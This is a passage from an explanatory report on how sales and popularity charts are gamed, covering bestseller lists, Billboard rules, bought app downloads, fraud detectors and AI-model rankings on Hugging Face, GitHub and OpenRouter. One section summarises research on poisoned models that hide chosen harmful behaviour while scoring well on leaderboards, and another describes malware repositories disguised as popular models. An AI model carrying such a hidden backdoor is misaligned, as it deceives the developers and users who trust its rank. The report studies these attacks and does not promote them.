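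Both groups' sales declined because nearly all novels' sales do. About three quarters of the novels in the data had their best sales week within a month of release. Sorensen explains in *The Surprising Impact of the Bestseller List* (Stanford Graduate School of Business) that the list mostly slows the decline and seldom makes a book's sales rise.

To use all the data, Sorensen modeled each week's sales as a fraction of the week before:

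sales this week = *λ* × sales last week + chance

If *λ* is 0.7, a book loses 30% of its sales every week. A first appearance on the list raised *λ* by about 0.087 for that week, and later weeks on the list had no clear effect. Sorensen took this as a sign that the list raises sales because readers learn something new from it. Shops display and discount a bestseller for as long as it is listed, so an effect caused by promotion should have lasted as long.

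For a book with a *λ* of 0.7 that makes the list in its fourth week, the gain is about 4% of the year's sales. The manuscript's figure is higher, at 13.7%, because it is a percentage of the book's first-week sales. *Bestseller lists and product discovery in the subscription-based market* (Sim, Park and colleagues, 2022) quotes 4.3% from the published article.

The effect differed greatly between authors. Making the list had no measurable effect for well-established novelists, presumably because readers already expect John Grisham's next book to be a bestseller. For the 11 debut authors who made the list, *λ* rose by 0.35 on average, which by the same arithmetic adds about 17% to a year's sales. Eleven is a small sample, but nine of these authors had effects in the top quarter of all the books, so the result probably isn't due to a single novel.

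This result is the most encouraging one for people planning a timed campaign, since most of them are little known. But Sorensen's debut authors had publishers, places in bookshops and enough readers to make a national list without such a campaign. Selection for Oprah Winfrey's television book club also had a far greater effect than appearing on the list.

The New York Times list changes once a week, and its printed version was then about three weeks behind the sales. Sim and colleagues studied a chart much more like Amazon's. A large South Korean music service displayed its top 100 songs and updated the ranking every hour based on the previous hour's activity. It also kept the songs ranked 101 to 250 at web addresses that ordinary users never saw. The researchers collected all 250 rankings every hour for four weeks in the spring of 2017 and compared songs just inside the visible chart with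 songs just outside it.

Songs with nearly the same number of plays land just inside or just outside the top 100 largely by chance, so any jump in demand at place 100 should come from the chart. Being listed brought 11–13% more new listeners and 2–3% more plays. The researchers also looked for jumps at places 80, 90, 110 and 120, where the display did not change, and found no clear ones.

The gain was about 12 new listeners and 35 plays an hour, so a song that stayed in 100th place for 12 hours would gain around 150 listeners. The estimated effect was smaller for a song that had only just entered the chart, as it would after a burst, with about 7% more new listeners and no measurable rise in plays. Sim and colleagues suspect that a song has to be visible for several hours before the full effect appears.

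Getting a song onto the chart can take far more plays than it brings. The song in 101st place averaged about 1,340 plays an hour, so somebody pushing a song with no audience would have to arrange roughly that many to gain, at best, another 35 in the following hour. A song already in 105th place would need only a small push for the same gain. A burst of plays on a chart like this therefore mainly helps songs that were nearly on it anyway.

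Sim and colleagues also collected the results of earlier studies, some of which appear below with their own.

| Where | What people saw | Effect on the listed items |
|---|---|---|
| A restaurant | The five most popular dishes | 13–20% more orders |
| US bookshops | The New York Times list | About 4% more sales |
| Spotify | The Global Top 50 | About 4% more plays |
| The South Korean music service | The hourly top 100 | 11–13% more new listeners, 2–3% more plays |
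| Apple's App Store, paid apps | The top lists | More downloads |
| Apple's App Store, free apps | The top lists | No significant effect |

These figures measure different things over different periods, so they can't be used to rank the charts. Together, they suggest that a place on a chart usually raises an item's sales by a few per cent, or somewhat more. None comes close to the jump that *Machine of Death* made.

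The studies suggest different reasons why charts work. In the restaurant, a list of randomly chosen dishes had no significant effect, so diners were apparently responding to the fact that other people had ordered the dish. On the music service, even people who already knew a song played it more once it was listed, and reaching the top 50 or the top 25 brought no extra benefit. This looks more like people playing whatever songs they are shown.

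Sim and colleagues suggest that price may explain the difference. Somebody who pays for a dish or an app has more reason to ask what others chose than a music subscriber, who loses only three minutes on a bad song. *The Impact of Bestseller Rank on Demand* (Carare, 2012) used daily data on the top 100 apps sold through Apple's store to estimate that customers would pay about $4.50 more for a top-ranked app than for the same app without a rank. The premium fell steeply over the first few places but still mattered for apps in the upper half of the list.

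Books cost money, so they are probably more like paid apps than like songs on a subscription. If so, the difference between first place and tenth could matter quite a lot to a book's sales, at least while it lasts. (Sorensen found no sign that the top of the New York Times list did more for a book than the bottom, but he points out that most books at the top were expected to be there.)

### When the popularity is false

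Most items in those studies reached the chart because they were popular. A burst of purchases puts an item there that isn't, and its effect on later sales is less clear. People might trust the chart and buy the item, which would make it popular, or they might try it and dislike it, and its ranking would fall.

In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) tested whether false popularity can become real. They ran an online music market in which 12,207 people listened to songs by unknown bands and could download the ones they liked. Some of these people saw an inverted popularity chart, in which the least downloaded song appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became at least partly real. But the very best songs recovered in the long run, and people who saw the false chart downloaded fewer songs overall.

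*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how such a recovery can happen. Many people pick whatever is most popular, but a fair number pick what they think is best. Each of these choices makes the better option a little more popular, which gives later people a reason to choose it too, and eventually it may take the lead.

The effect of a changed ranking faded faster in an experiment on a real service. Godinho de Matos and colleagues (2016), as summarised by Sim and colleagues, randomly reordered the most popular films on a telecommunications company's video-on-demand service. Films that moved up sold more at first, but customers soon went back to choosing the better films, apparently because they could find out about them elsewhere.

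The experiments probably had different results because people could look up the films but not the unknown bands. An obscure self-published book is closer to the unknown bands, so a campaign is more likely to work for it. However, download counts in the music market never fell, so a false lead stayed on display until other songs overtook it. On Amazon the score fades, so a campaign has only a day or two to attract other buyers.

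The clearest evidence of what happens on a fast chart comes from the market for app downloads. *Paying Incumbents and Customers to Enter an Industry* (Bresnahan, Li and Yin, 2016) uses records from a company that paid people to install apps. Developers offered rewards, which users collected as tokens they could exchange for things like gift cards, and the downloads counted towards the app's place on Apple's top lists. Most of these users never opened the app again, so the developers were paying only for the rank.

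The records covered 193 days in 2014 and 2015, and 344 of the apps appeared in Apple's top 500 at some point. In the raw data, each $100 in rewards was associated with a 13.6% better rank the next day. Better apps also tended to spend more, so the researchers compared each app only with itself on other days, which reduced the improvement to 6.7%. The company and others in the chain kept about two thirds of what developers spent, so each $100 a developer spent improved an app's rank by about 2.2%, roughly the difference between 50th place and 49th.

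On these figures, a developer whose app would otherwise have ranked 500th had to spend more than $17,000 to put it in the top ten for a day. The researchers looked for effects over the following ten days and found that the spending changed only the next day's rank. Apple's list seems to have counted little beyond a single day's downloads.

The rank faded at once, and the users whom developers had paid to download the app were worthless as customers. A campaign could be profitable only if ordinary users noticed the app during its day on the list, tried it and kept it. Bresnahan and colleagues used the rank histories of 2,306 free apps to fit a model of how apps spread, and estimated from it how often a campaign was worthwhile. For the median app, a download by someone who wanted it was worth about 70% of the cost of a bought download. Developers therefore lost money in the first days and were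 betting on the app's later growth.

Buying downloads probably didn't win most of them a lasting place on the lists. In a larger set of 5,518 apps that had spent at least eight days on a top list, 12% were on a list on the day of release and 47% on day 12, but only about 17% after six months. An app's place in its first week was a poor predictor of its place a week later, but by the third month places had become much more stable. The researchers attributed the early peak to bought downloads. Developers had told them in interviews that buying downloads at launch was common, but the researchers had no record of which of these apps had done so, and ordinary launch publicity could produce a similar peak.

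The apps that did well later were the ones users rated highly. Nothing the researchers could see beforehand, such as the type of app, predicted which apps would do well. A developer with a good app may well have gained from a burst, but could not have known in advance that the app was good enough.

### Why a cheap first place sells so little

On Amazon, the same trade-off explains why the cheapest campaigns bring so few readers. Three quick sales might keep a book on top of a category of 100 books for about six hours, but the category's usual leader sells less than half a copy in that time, on average. Even if first place doubled that rate, the author would gain less than half a sale. The banner may add a little by catching the eye of people who find the book in some other way.

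A list that many shoppers look at is worth much more and takes many more sales to lead. *Machine of Death* needed thousands of buyers, and they were real readers who could recommend the book once it arrived. For an unknown author with an audience like that and a book that strangers enjoy, concentrating the sales on one day is probably worthwhile, since it costs no more than selling the same copies over a month. If the author has to pay for the buyers, the extra sales will rarely cover that expense.

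An author can claim the bestseller title after leading even the least competitive category on Amazon. The title costs about $3, whatever it is worth to a consultant or speaker, and doesn't depend on readers liking the book.

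## How have Amazon and other chart keepers tried to stop timed campaigns?

Amazon's help page about sales ranks has no rule against supporters all buying a book on the same day. Amazon excludes cancelled orders, so an author can't raise a book's rank by ordering a hundred copies and cancelling them once the list has changed. This exclusion doesn't affect copies that friends pay for but never open.

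Amazon doesn't count free downloads in its paid lists, so an author can't become a paid bestseller by giving away thousands of copies. After the promotion, the book returns to a paid rank that depends partly on its previous one. But a book can still reach number one on a free list, as The Hustle's romance novel showed, and Quartz reports that scammers exploit the five free days that Amazon allows authors in its KDP Select programme.

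Amazon allows each book on only three category lists, so an author can't collect first places in twenty obscure categories, but a single first place is enough to earn the bestseller title.

To earn the Best Seller badge, an item must lead a category of at least 100 products and meet an order threshold that Amazon doesn't disclose. Underwood's foot book got the badge after three sales in 2016, so the threshold was either tiny or not yet in force then. Even with a high threshold, a book that misses the badge can presumably still show "#1" in its product details, and the author can screenshot it.

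These rules make the cheapest campaigns a little harder, but they don't change the extra weight Amazon gives to recent sales, which is why a burst of purchases works.

### Billboard and the definition of a sale

Billboard, which publishes the main American music charts, has spent two decades deciding which purchases count as album sales. Its album chart, the Billboard 200, ranks albums weekly using figures collected by the data company Luminate. Purchases by a few dozen friends make no difference over a week, so artists have looked for ways to record more sales per fan.

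In 2004, Prince included the album *Musicology* with concert tickets, and it reached number three on Billboard's album chart, his best result in 13 years. According to Radio X's *Billboard Introduces Fan Packs to Album Charts* (2023), Billboard responded by requiring sellers to offer a cheaper ticket without the CD. Later it counted only the albums that ticket buyers redeemed, and many buyers never did. Artists then moved on to merchandise. In 2019, at least 16 acts, including Madonna and Vampire Weekend, reached number one partly by bundling albums with tickets or merchandise. Some fans who bought a T-shirt didn't know they had also bought a download.

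From January 2020, Billboard counted an album sold in a merchandise bundle only if the bundle cost at least $3.49 more than the merchandise alone. Exclaim!'s *Billboard Changes Rules for Bundled Album Sales* gives the example of a $40 T-shirt, which had to sell for at least $43.49 with an album. In October, Billboard stopped counting albums included in the price of something else, so an album counted only if the buyer chose to add it.

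Under the same reform, physical albums count when the shop ships them, according to the Official Charts Company's *Billboard announces new chart rules* (2020). Artists could no longer give buyers an instant download that counted immediately while the record followed later. But a label can still produce a burst in a single week's chart by taking orders for months and shipping them all in release week, without asking anyone to buy at a particular time.

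Box sets still counted if all the merchandise fitted inside the box, and demand for them grew immediately. The founder of one merchandise company told Billboard that a proper box-set campaign could lift an album from 20th place to eighth. In 2023, Billboard allowed bundles again as "fan packs", with no more than two per album. Each pack must contain a physical album, the shop must also sell every item separately, and Luminate and Billboard must approve the pack beforehand. Complete Music Update covered the change in *Billboard updates chart rules on bundles yet again* (2023).

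A further set of rules followed in 2025, after several stars had sold albums far below the usual price to secure a number one. Whiskey Riff's *Billboard Just Cracked Down on Bots* (2025) and American Songwriter's *How Billboard Aims to Stop Chart Manipulation With New Rules* (2025) list the main ones, which apply mostly to artists' own web shops:

| Rule from 2025 | What it stops | What still gets through |
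|---|---|---|
| Buyers of digital albums must redeem them and pass a test that screens out automated programs | Scripts that buy albums, and albums that nobody collects | Fans who download an album they won't play |
| CDs must cost at least $7.99 and vinyl records at least $15.99 | Selling albums almost for nothing | Anybody willing to pay the minimum |
| An album may have at most four exclusive digital versions, and none may go on sale partway through the first week | Endless new covers, and late additions in a close race | A fan who buys all four |
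| Shops must supply tracking, location and other data for shipments outside established sales trends | Invented shipments, and one buyer posing as many | Orders that stay within the usual trend |

A shop that submits illegitimate data three times in a year can lose its right to report for at least 90 days. Luminate also makes it hard to set up a shop just for one campaign. Its current terms, *Report Music Sales and Streaming*, require a new shop to supply four weeks of trial data and be able to report on several artists. Its *Fan Pack Sales Reporting Requirements* (2023) already ruled out one-time reports. Shops must screen online sales of physical albums for bulk purchases, and streaming services may report only a limited number of plays of the same song by one user in a day.

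Other countries' charts have similar rules. ARIA, which runs Australia's charts, says it doesn't count copies that one customer buys together. The *Official UK Album Chart Rules* (2023) allow the compiler to exclude a shop whose figures look misleading.

Billboard can also change how much a sale counts relative to streams. Since January 2026, one album sale has counted as much as 1,000 paid or 2,500 free streams, down from 1,250 and 3,750, according to Hypebeast's *Billboard Changes Chart Rules to Give Paid Streaming More Power* (2025). The weight of free streams is now going up again, to two thirds of a paid stream, as Houghton (2026) reports in *Free Streams Count More on Billboard Charts, YouTube Returns*. Each change makes purchases count for a little less, but a fan who buys four versions still adds the equivalent of 4,000 paid streams.

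New products also keep appearing. In October 2026, Billboard began counting "smart media" albums, such as a card that unlocks music when a fan taps it with a phone. Each counts as half an album on the Billboard 200, and an album can have at most two such versions, according to Houghton's *Billboard, Luminate Add NFC and Smart Media to Charts*.

Perhaps the most useful rule is in Luminate's *About the Charts*, which excludes any tactic or product that the eligibility rules don't mention. Billboard and Luminate review those rules every quarter. An artist with a new kind of bundle now has to get it accepted before it can count, whereas in the 2010s Billboard usually banned bundles after they had produced number ones.

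### The New York Times and *Handbook for Mortals*

The New York Times bestseller list covers a week of sales, so no book can lead it for just an hour. The paper keeps secret which shops it collects figures from, and its editors decide whether to include bulk purchases. A dagger beside a title means that some shops reported bulk orders, as iNFOnews explains. Donald Trump Jr.'s *Triggered* carried one in 2019, according to Michigan Public (2019).

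The dagger makes a careful reader suspicious, but the book keeps its place on the list and its author can still call it a bestseller. The dagger also works only if shops recognize bulk orders.

In August 2017, *Handbook for Mortals*, a novel by Lani Sarem, got past that check. It came from the new publishing arm of GeekNation, a pop culture website. Within days of its release, it was number one among young adult hardcovers, without a dagger. The novelist Phil Stamper and other young adult writers, who follow new books in their field closely, had never heard of it and started asking booksellers about it.

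Publishers Weekly reported that a Las Vegas bookseller had described orders for 29 copies at the city's three Barnes & Noble shops. Stamper said that a larger order would have counted as a corporate sale. Publishers Weekly also reported that a caller elsewhere asked a bookseller whether the shop reported to the Times, then ordered 87 copies for an event. Another shop reportedly received an order for 1,200. Jane Friedman's *Gaming the New York Times Bestseller List* describes the same method, in which somebody rang shops, asked whether they reported to the Times, and placed a bulk order if they did.

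The sales tracker BookScan recorded 18,597 copies that week but kept the novel off its own bestseller list because it didn't meet the requirements. Books+Publishing reported that the book ranked only 34,765th on Amazon on 25 August. That rank is oddly low, even if each sale's weight in Amazon's ranking halves every day. If Amazon had sold a tenth of the recorded copies, they would still have counted as about 30 new sales six days later, and a book at that rank probably sold only a handful of copies a week.

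The Times sends its list to the trade ten days before printing it. A little more than a day after sending this one, it removed the book, saying the sales did not meet its criteria. A spokesman called this a "very rare occurrence" (iNFOnews, *NYT pulls book from bestseller list over suspicious sales*, 2017). The American Booksellers Association, which had placed the book second on its own young adult list, also dropped it, citing "an unusual pattern of purchases" (Associated Press, 2017). Sarem denied knowing of any manipulation and said thousands of copies had sold through advance orders at fan conventions.

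The paper's own check had failed, since whoever placed the orders apparently knew how large an order could be before it attracted attention. Keeping the panel of shops secret didn't help much either, because a caller could ask a shop whether it was on the panel. People who knew the market caught the campaign because they saw the list before it was final and had time to make some calls. Amazon's lists have no such review period, so by the time anyone questions a number one ranking, the book's author already has a screenshot of it.

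Outsiders can also miss campaigns that produce less surprising results. Stamper's group noticed the book because it was an unfamiliar title at the top of a list they read closely. A well-known author who bought a few thousand copies to move from twelfth place to eighth would probably not have surprised anyone.

### Amazon's penalties

Amazon tries to detect manipulation but says little about how. It told Jane Friedman's newsletter in *Is the Honeymoon Over* that it doesn't tolerate "sales rank abuse" and keeps the details of its tools from potential abusers. When it suspects manipulation, it can hide a book's rank, which removes the book from the charts and largely from Amazon's recommendations.

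Amazon has also taken legal action. In 2017, it began arbitration against several people it accused of selling services that inflated authors' results, and in spring 2018 it filed a court case. Much of this concerned fake accounts "reading" books in Kindle Unlimited, where authors earn money from pages read, so bestseller rank was only part of the dispute.

Letters that Amazon sent to authors in 2017 referred to purchases or borrows "originating from accounts attempting to manipulate sales rank". This wording suggests that Amazon was judging the buyers rather than the speed of the sales. Amazon told authors that they were responsible for what their marketing services did, and advised them to avoid any service that guaranteed a return.

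Some of these authors had done nothing wrong. Gaughran (2018), in *Innocent Author Rank Stripped*, describes three penalties that Amazon gave the novelist Kristi Belcamino in four months. On 18 September 2017, an advertisement in BookBub, a newsletter about cheap ebooks, took one of Belcamino's free books to third place in the free chart. Amazon then hid the book's rank until 22 October. In December, another Belcamino novel lost its rank as soon as it became free, before any advertising had started. Amazon first blamed manipulation, then a technical fault, and finally wrote that it had confirmed there was no manipulation and had sent the accusation in error.

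Before the next promotion, in January, Belcamino warned Amazon of the dates and named the sites involved. The rank vanished again on the first free day. Amazon restored it in time for the main advertisement and apologised by phone, but did not explain further.

Gaughran campaigns for authors and chose a case that would embarrass Amazon, so we can't tell from it how often such mistakes happen. But he had written about other authors who had received the same letter, and he argued that Amazon was sending these letters while leaving serious cheats alone. He also suggested that manipulators might be buying or borrowing innocent authors' books to create confusion or to test Amazon's limits. If so, a method that looks for suspicious accounts will sometimes find them in the sales records of authors who never hired them. It would be fairer to stop counting those accounts' purchases and leave the author's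 rank alone until there is evidence that the author paid for them.

### A detector for app charts

Researchers have been more open about detection than Amazon has, mostly in work on app stores, where developers buy downloads to climb the charts. In *Ranking fraud detection for mobile apps*, Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2013) tried to find such campaigns using public data on daily chart positions and user ratings.

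Their method first narrows each app's history to "leading sessions", the periods when the app ranked above a certain place, such as 300th. It joins periods that are close together into one session. A week-long campaign from two years ago would hardly show in an app's lifetime average, but it stands out within its own session.

Next, the method splits each spell into a rise, a stay near the peak and a fall. An app that people like tends to climb as word spreads and sink slowly as interest fades, while one with bought downloads tends to shoot up, stay briefly and drop when the developer stops paying. The researchers measured how steep the rise and fall were, and how high the app ranked relative to how long it stayed there. They also counted the spells in a session, because repeated short spells may mean repeated purchases.

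Suppose one app climbs from 300th place to 10th in a day, while another takes 29 days. The first gains 290 places a day and the second gains 10. Neither number means much alone, so the researchers compared each session with all the others and estimated how likely an ordinary app was to produce a value so extreme. They treated a lower probability as stronger evidence of fraud.

An app's ratings during a session counted as further evidence if they were much better than its usual ones or had an unusual mix of stars. The method then combined all the signals into one score. It gave more weight to signals that tended to agree with the rest, so it didn't need a list of known frauds to train on.

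They applied this to Apple's top 300 free and top 300 paid apps from February 2010 to September 2012, which covered 9,784 free apps and 5,261 paid ones. With no official record of who had cheated, they asked people who knew the App Store to judge a selection of sessions. The combined score matched these judgements better than chart positions or ratings alone. This is encouraging but inconclusive, because the judges presumably relied on much the same signs that the method uses.

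The bigger difficulty is that honest successes can also be sudden. *Strong Women Stay Young*, for example, jumped after a newspaper article. Its slow decline afterwards would have suggested that the jump was genuine, but chart keepers would most like to know on the first day, when genuine and bought jumps look the same.

Later work added evidence that is harder to attribute to innocent causes. The longer journal version of the study, *Discovery of ranking fraud for mobile apps*, also examined written reviews. *Toward detecting collusive ranking manipulation attackers in mobile app markets* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2017) searched for groups of accounts that promote apps together, instead of starting from the apps' ranks. Such accounts work for many developers, so they leave a pattern that doesn't appear in any single app's chart history.

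*Search Rank Fraud De-Anonymization in Online Systems* (2018) tried to identify the people behind fake-review accounts. The study surveyed 58 sellers of fake activity, then monitored 13,087 Google Play apps for more than six months. It found suspicious groups of reviewers on 1,056 of the apps, about 8%, and nearly 30% of those apps' reviews were duplicates. Google was removing some of the fake reviews, but some accounts posted them again, in one case 37 times.

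Google announced new measures against fraudulent installs in October 2016 and later delisted a start-up over fake downloads, according to a news report cited in *Uncovering Download Fraud Activities in Mobile App Markets* (2019). But *Understanding Incentivized Mobile App Installs on Google Play Store* (2020) found that companies openly sold paid installs and that Google did little to enforce its policies against them.

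### What a longer window costs

A chart keeper who can't tell genuine bursts of sales from artificial ones could reduce the effect of both by counting old sales for longer, but the chart would then be slower to show real changes in popularity.

In another example with a decaying score, the leading book sells two copies an hour. One newcomer sells all its copies in a single hour. Another has found a real audience and sells four copies an hour, day after day.

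| Half-life | Copies the burst needs to take the lead | Wait before the real success takes the lead |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | About 18 | 6 hours |
| 1 day | About 70 | 1 day |
| 1 week | About 486 | 1 week |
| 30 days | About 2,080 | 30 days |

The two columns grow together. A book that sells twice as fast as the leader needs exactly one half-life to overtake it, so a half-life long enough to make bursts seven times as expensive also makes that book wait seven times as long. A book that sells ten times as fast as the leader needs under four hours with a half-life of a day and about 25 hours with a half-life of a week. A longer half-life therefore mostly holds back moderate successes, the books that could use a chart's help.

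A less obvious disadvantage of a slow chart is that a bought lead lasts longer. A burst of purchases twice as large as it needs to be keeps a book in front for one half-life, however long the half-life is. Somebody with enough money to take the lead can therefore keep it for a week or a month, while Amazon's lists would have dropped the book the next day.

Amazon already publishes a slower measure for some books. Its search and product pages may show how many customers bought, read or listened to a title in the last 30 days, updated daily, according to Amazon's *Book Trends Data*. Because the measure counts customers, a person who buys ten copies should add no more than a person who buys one. Koboldt's 57 or so buyers would have added about 57 to the count for a month, while a book with two new customers an hour would show 1,440. Amazon shows the number only above a minimum level of activity,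 which it doesn't disclose, so the foot book would almost certainly have had no number.

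## Can a burst of use lift an AI model on popularity rankings?

A burst can lift a model on Hugging Face's trending list. In May 2026, a malicious copy of an OpenAI model reached number one there in under 18 hours, helped by likes that almost certainly came from fake accounts. On other rankings, the main obstacle is cost. A star on the code-sharing site GitHub sold for as little as 10 cents in 2024, while a day in OpenRouter's top ten would have cost more than $100,000 in September 2026.

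### Likes and downloads on Hugging Face

Hugging Face counts each model's likes and downloads. *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of popular models on the site, notes that users have to log in to like a model, whereas downloads include automated calls from scripts. The correlation between the two counts was only 0.36, so a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

Downloads cost nothing and are easy to inflate. Hugging Face counts requests for information about a file, so a model can gain a "download" without anyone fetching it. For datasets, the site treats everything that one internet address downloads within five minutes as a single download, according to Hugging Face's *Datasets Download Stats*. Its rules for models don't mention such a limit, and *Publisher Analytics*, also from Hugging Face, warns that the ordinary figures count repeat downloads by the same user.

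Download counts are still somewhat useful. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which measures the use of open models, found that bots and repeated downloads inflate the totals, particularly for small models, but that the other available usage data show much the same trends. Hugging Face may also correct its totals afterwards. In July 2026, users noticed that the all-time counts of several models were falling. A reply in the forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* suggested filtering or a correction as possible reasons, though nobody outside the company could confirm the cause.

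Recent likes probably matter most in Hugging Face's unpublished trending formula. In July 2025, Kimi K2 Instruct, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had the highest trending score among 1.86 million models. Its score was 479, the same as its number of likes, and it had only about 13,000 downloads. Some models with over 100 million downloads scored lower. If the score is roughly a count of the past week's likes, a few hundred accounts acting together can push a model to the top of the list.

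In May 2026, a malicious repository (a folder of files for others to download) was trending on Hugging Face. It had a similar name and a nearly identical description to Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text, which OpenAI had released in late April (The Hacker News, 2026). The repository contained a program that stole passwords and cryptocurrency from Windows computers. HiddenLayer, the security company that found it, describes the case in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026).

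The repository received 667 likes and about 244,000 downloads as it rose to first place. Of the accounts that liked it, 504 had names made of a first name, a last name and three digits, and 153 had names made of an adjective, a noun and four digits. Only ten had other kinds of names. Some of the same accounts followed another user, who in April had uploaded six repositories containing nearly the same malicious program.

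Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it. It is unclear how many people ran the program, because the download count was presumably inflated too. Unlike most authors, an attacker doesn't need the rank to last, because he profits from each victim immediately. A few hours at the top of a list may be enough if developers check it for new models.

### Malicious models and leaderboards

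Suri, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) had warned of something similar a year earlier in *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models*. They argued that attackers could use leaderboards to spread poisoned models, which usually work normally but misbehave in ways the attacker has chosen. An attacker could raise such a model's rank on a benchmark by training it on the test data, or on a voting board by coordinating votes. The researchers built models that hid harmful behaviour and still scored competitively in text generation, text-to-speech, image generation and text embedding, which turns text into numbers for searching.

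People readily download models from strangers. In May 2025, modified versions of existing models accounted for more than a third of all downloads of text-generation models on Hugging Face. One person's compressed version of Microsoft's Phi 3.5-mini had 304,000 downloads that month, compared with 316,000 for Microsoft's own version.

These figures don't show that a high rank causes downloads, since people may have found the models through links or recommendations. The experiments also concern what an attacker could do, and the attacker in May 2026 used a much simpler method. A poisoned model has to be good enough to score well, but the fake Privacy Filter only needed a convincing description and enough likes.

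Other malicious uploads have collected downloads without any known campaign. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму*, a Russian news report by Antipov (2026), covers 31 repositories that Pluto Security found in autumn 2026. Most or all of them posed as small versions of Alibaba's Qwen2 model and ran programs that mined cryptocurrency or gave the attacker access to the machine. One had 28,412 downloads by 28 October, and Hugging Face's automatic scans had missed it. After the site removed the accounts behind the first wave, 19 more repositories appeared within days. The main cryptocurrency wallet had received only about $5,000, and Pluto Security warned that the number of downloads is not the number of infected servers.

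Most malicious models probably stay obscure. For *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories, mainly for code hidden in a popular file format, and found five malicious ones. The five had 2,428 downloads in total, about 1% of the count displayed for the fake Privacy Filter after 18 hours.

### Fake stars on GitHub

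Many AI projects publish their code on GitHub, where users can "star" a project to bookmark it or show that they like it. Old stars count as much as new ones in a project's total, but GitHub also has a Trending page for projects that are currently attracting attention. Investors look at star counts when they judge start-ups, so a young AI company has a reason to want more stars.

*Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) looks for bought stars among 326 million given between July 2019 and December 2024. Its tool, StarScout, searches for two kinds of suspicious behaviour. The first is an account starring one project, doing at most one other thing there on the same day and showing no other activity. The second is a group of accounts starring the same projects at about the same time. StarScout flags a group of at least 50 accounts and ten projects if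 each project received stars from at least half of the accounts within 30 days.

Honest users sometimes behave like this by chance, and fake accounts also star famous projects to look normal. The researchers therefore flagged a project only if, in at least one month, it received more than 50 suspected stars and these made up over half of that month's total. Suspected stars also had to make up more than 10% of all its stars.

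StarScout found 6.0 million suspected fake stars. After the stricter test, 18,617 projects and about 301,000 accounts remained. The numbers rose sharply in 2024. In July of that year, 3,499 projects were under suspicion, about a sixth of the projects that gained at least 50 stars that month.

No official list of fake stars exists, so the researchers tested StarScout's results indirectly. StarScout detected 81% of the projects in a malware campaign that other investigators had already exposed. By January 2025, 90% of the projects it flagged had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample. This is good evidence that most of the flagged projects were doing something improper, though it doesn't prove that every one of them bought stars.

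Sellers charged between $0.10 and $2 a star in July 2024, so a 99-cent book cost about as much as ten of the cheapest stars. The stricter test left 3.81 million suspected stars, or about 205 per project, which would have cost between $20 and $400. (At the same prices, the 667 likes on the fake Privacy Filter would have cost between $67 and about $1,330, but the attacker may have created the accounts without paying anyone.)

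Few of these campaigns reached the Trending page. The researchers matched only 78 of the 18,617 projects (0.4%) to an archive of the page, though the archive covers just five programming languages and so misses some projects that trended. They took this as a sign that GitHub's formula filters out most false popularity. That may be right, but a couple of hundred stars may also have been too few to trend, even if they looked real. AI projects made up 25 of the 78, more than any other category.

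Most of the deleted projects seem to have been malware posing as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, and 84% of all the projects were active for less than ten days. GitHub kept removing them in 2025. The researchers reported 130 phishing projects that were still online, and all were gone by August. AI projects made up 17% of the surviving projects that the researchers classified, the largest category after spam, and many were start-up products or code for academic papers.

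For such projects, the question is whether bought stars attract real ones. He and colleagues modeled each project's real stars in a month using its real and fake stars in earlier months:

| A 1% increase in | Real stars one month later | Two months later | After that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real stars | +0.36% | +0.15% | +0.10% |
| Fake stars | +0.07% | +0.03% | −0.04% |

Doubling a month's fake stars goes with about 5% more real stars the next month, while doubling the real ones goes with about 29% more. The benefit of fake stars lasts less than two months and then turns into a small loss. The fake stars may not cause the loss, because developers who resort to buying stars may also have projects that people don't want. Still, apps that bought downloads followed a similar pattern.

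A GitHub star counts towards a project's total whenever it arrives, so getting stars quickly helps only with the Trending page. But sellers promise to deliver within days or even hours, which makes their accounts act together in a way StarScout can detect.

### What a day in OpenRouter's top ten costs

OpenRouter's main chart is much harder to move. OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* listed Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in tenth place in mid-September 2026, with 2.43 trillion tokens handled in a week, or about 347 billion a day.

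Suppose somebody wanted another model to match that for a single day. In June 2026, Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Plus cost $0.325 per million tokens of input and $1.95 per million tokens of output, according to OpenRouter. A million input tokens therefore cost a third as much as a 99-cent book. If nearly all of the tokens were input, the cost would be

347,000 × $0.325 ≈ $113,000

For comparison, *Machine of Death* reached first place among all books on Amazon with about 5,000 sales in a day. Buying that many copies at 99 cents each would cost about $5,000.

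| Ranking | One unit | Price of a unit | What it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, a small category | A 99-cent ebook | $0.99 | 3 sales for first place in 2016 |
| Hugging Face, Trending | A like | Free with an account | 667 likes for first place in May 2026 |
| GitHub, total stars | A star | $0.10–$2 in July 2024 | About 205 stars in an average campaign |
| OpenRouter, one-day list | A million tokens | About $0.33 | About 347,000 million tokens to match tenth place in September 2026 |

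Timing still matters on OpenRouter's longer lists. Matching the tenth-placed model's weekly total would cost about $790,000. If the buyer used all the tokens on one day, the model would keep that total for seven days. If the buyer spread them evenly over a week, the model would reach the full total only on the last day, and its total would then start to fall.

A campaign costs much less if the buyer also owns the model, because most of the money presumably comes back to the company, leaving only OpenRouter's fee and the cost of running the model. A large AI company might be able to afford that, though it would still need a lot of computing power.

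First place is well out of reach for almost anyone else. In early December 2026, a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash led the weekly list with 77.8 trillion tokens, according to OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*. Its total had fallen by 28%, or about 30 trillion tokens, from the week before, but it was still far ahead of the second-placed model, which had 13 trillion. At Qwen's price, matching the leader for a day would cost about $3.6 million.

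OpenRouter's Trending list is far more vulnerable to a burst of use. It ranks models by the percentage change in their tokens between the previous seven days and the last seven. To keep little-used models from showing huge increases, the list requires at least one million tokens in the current week, but that many tokens cost only about 33 cents at Qwen's price. A model that went from 10,000 tokens to a million would show a rise of 9,900%. The list also puts up to five new models with no previous week at the top. A place on it therefore costs about as little as first place in one of Amazon's small categories, and is probably about as poor a measure of popularity.

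### Free launch periods

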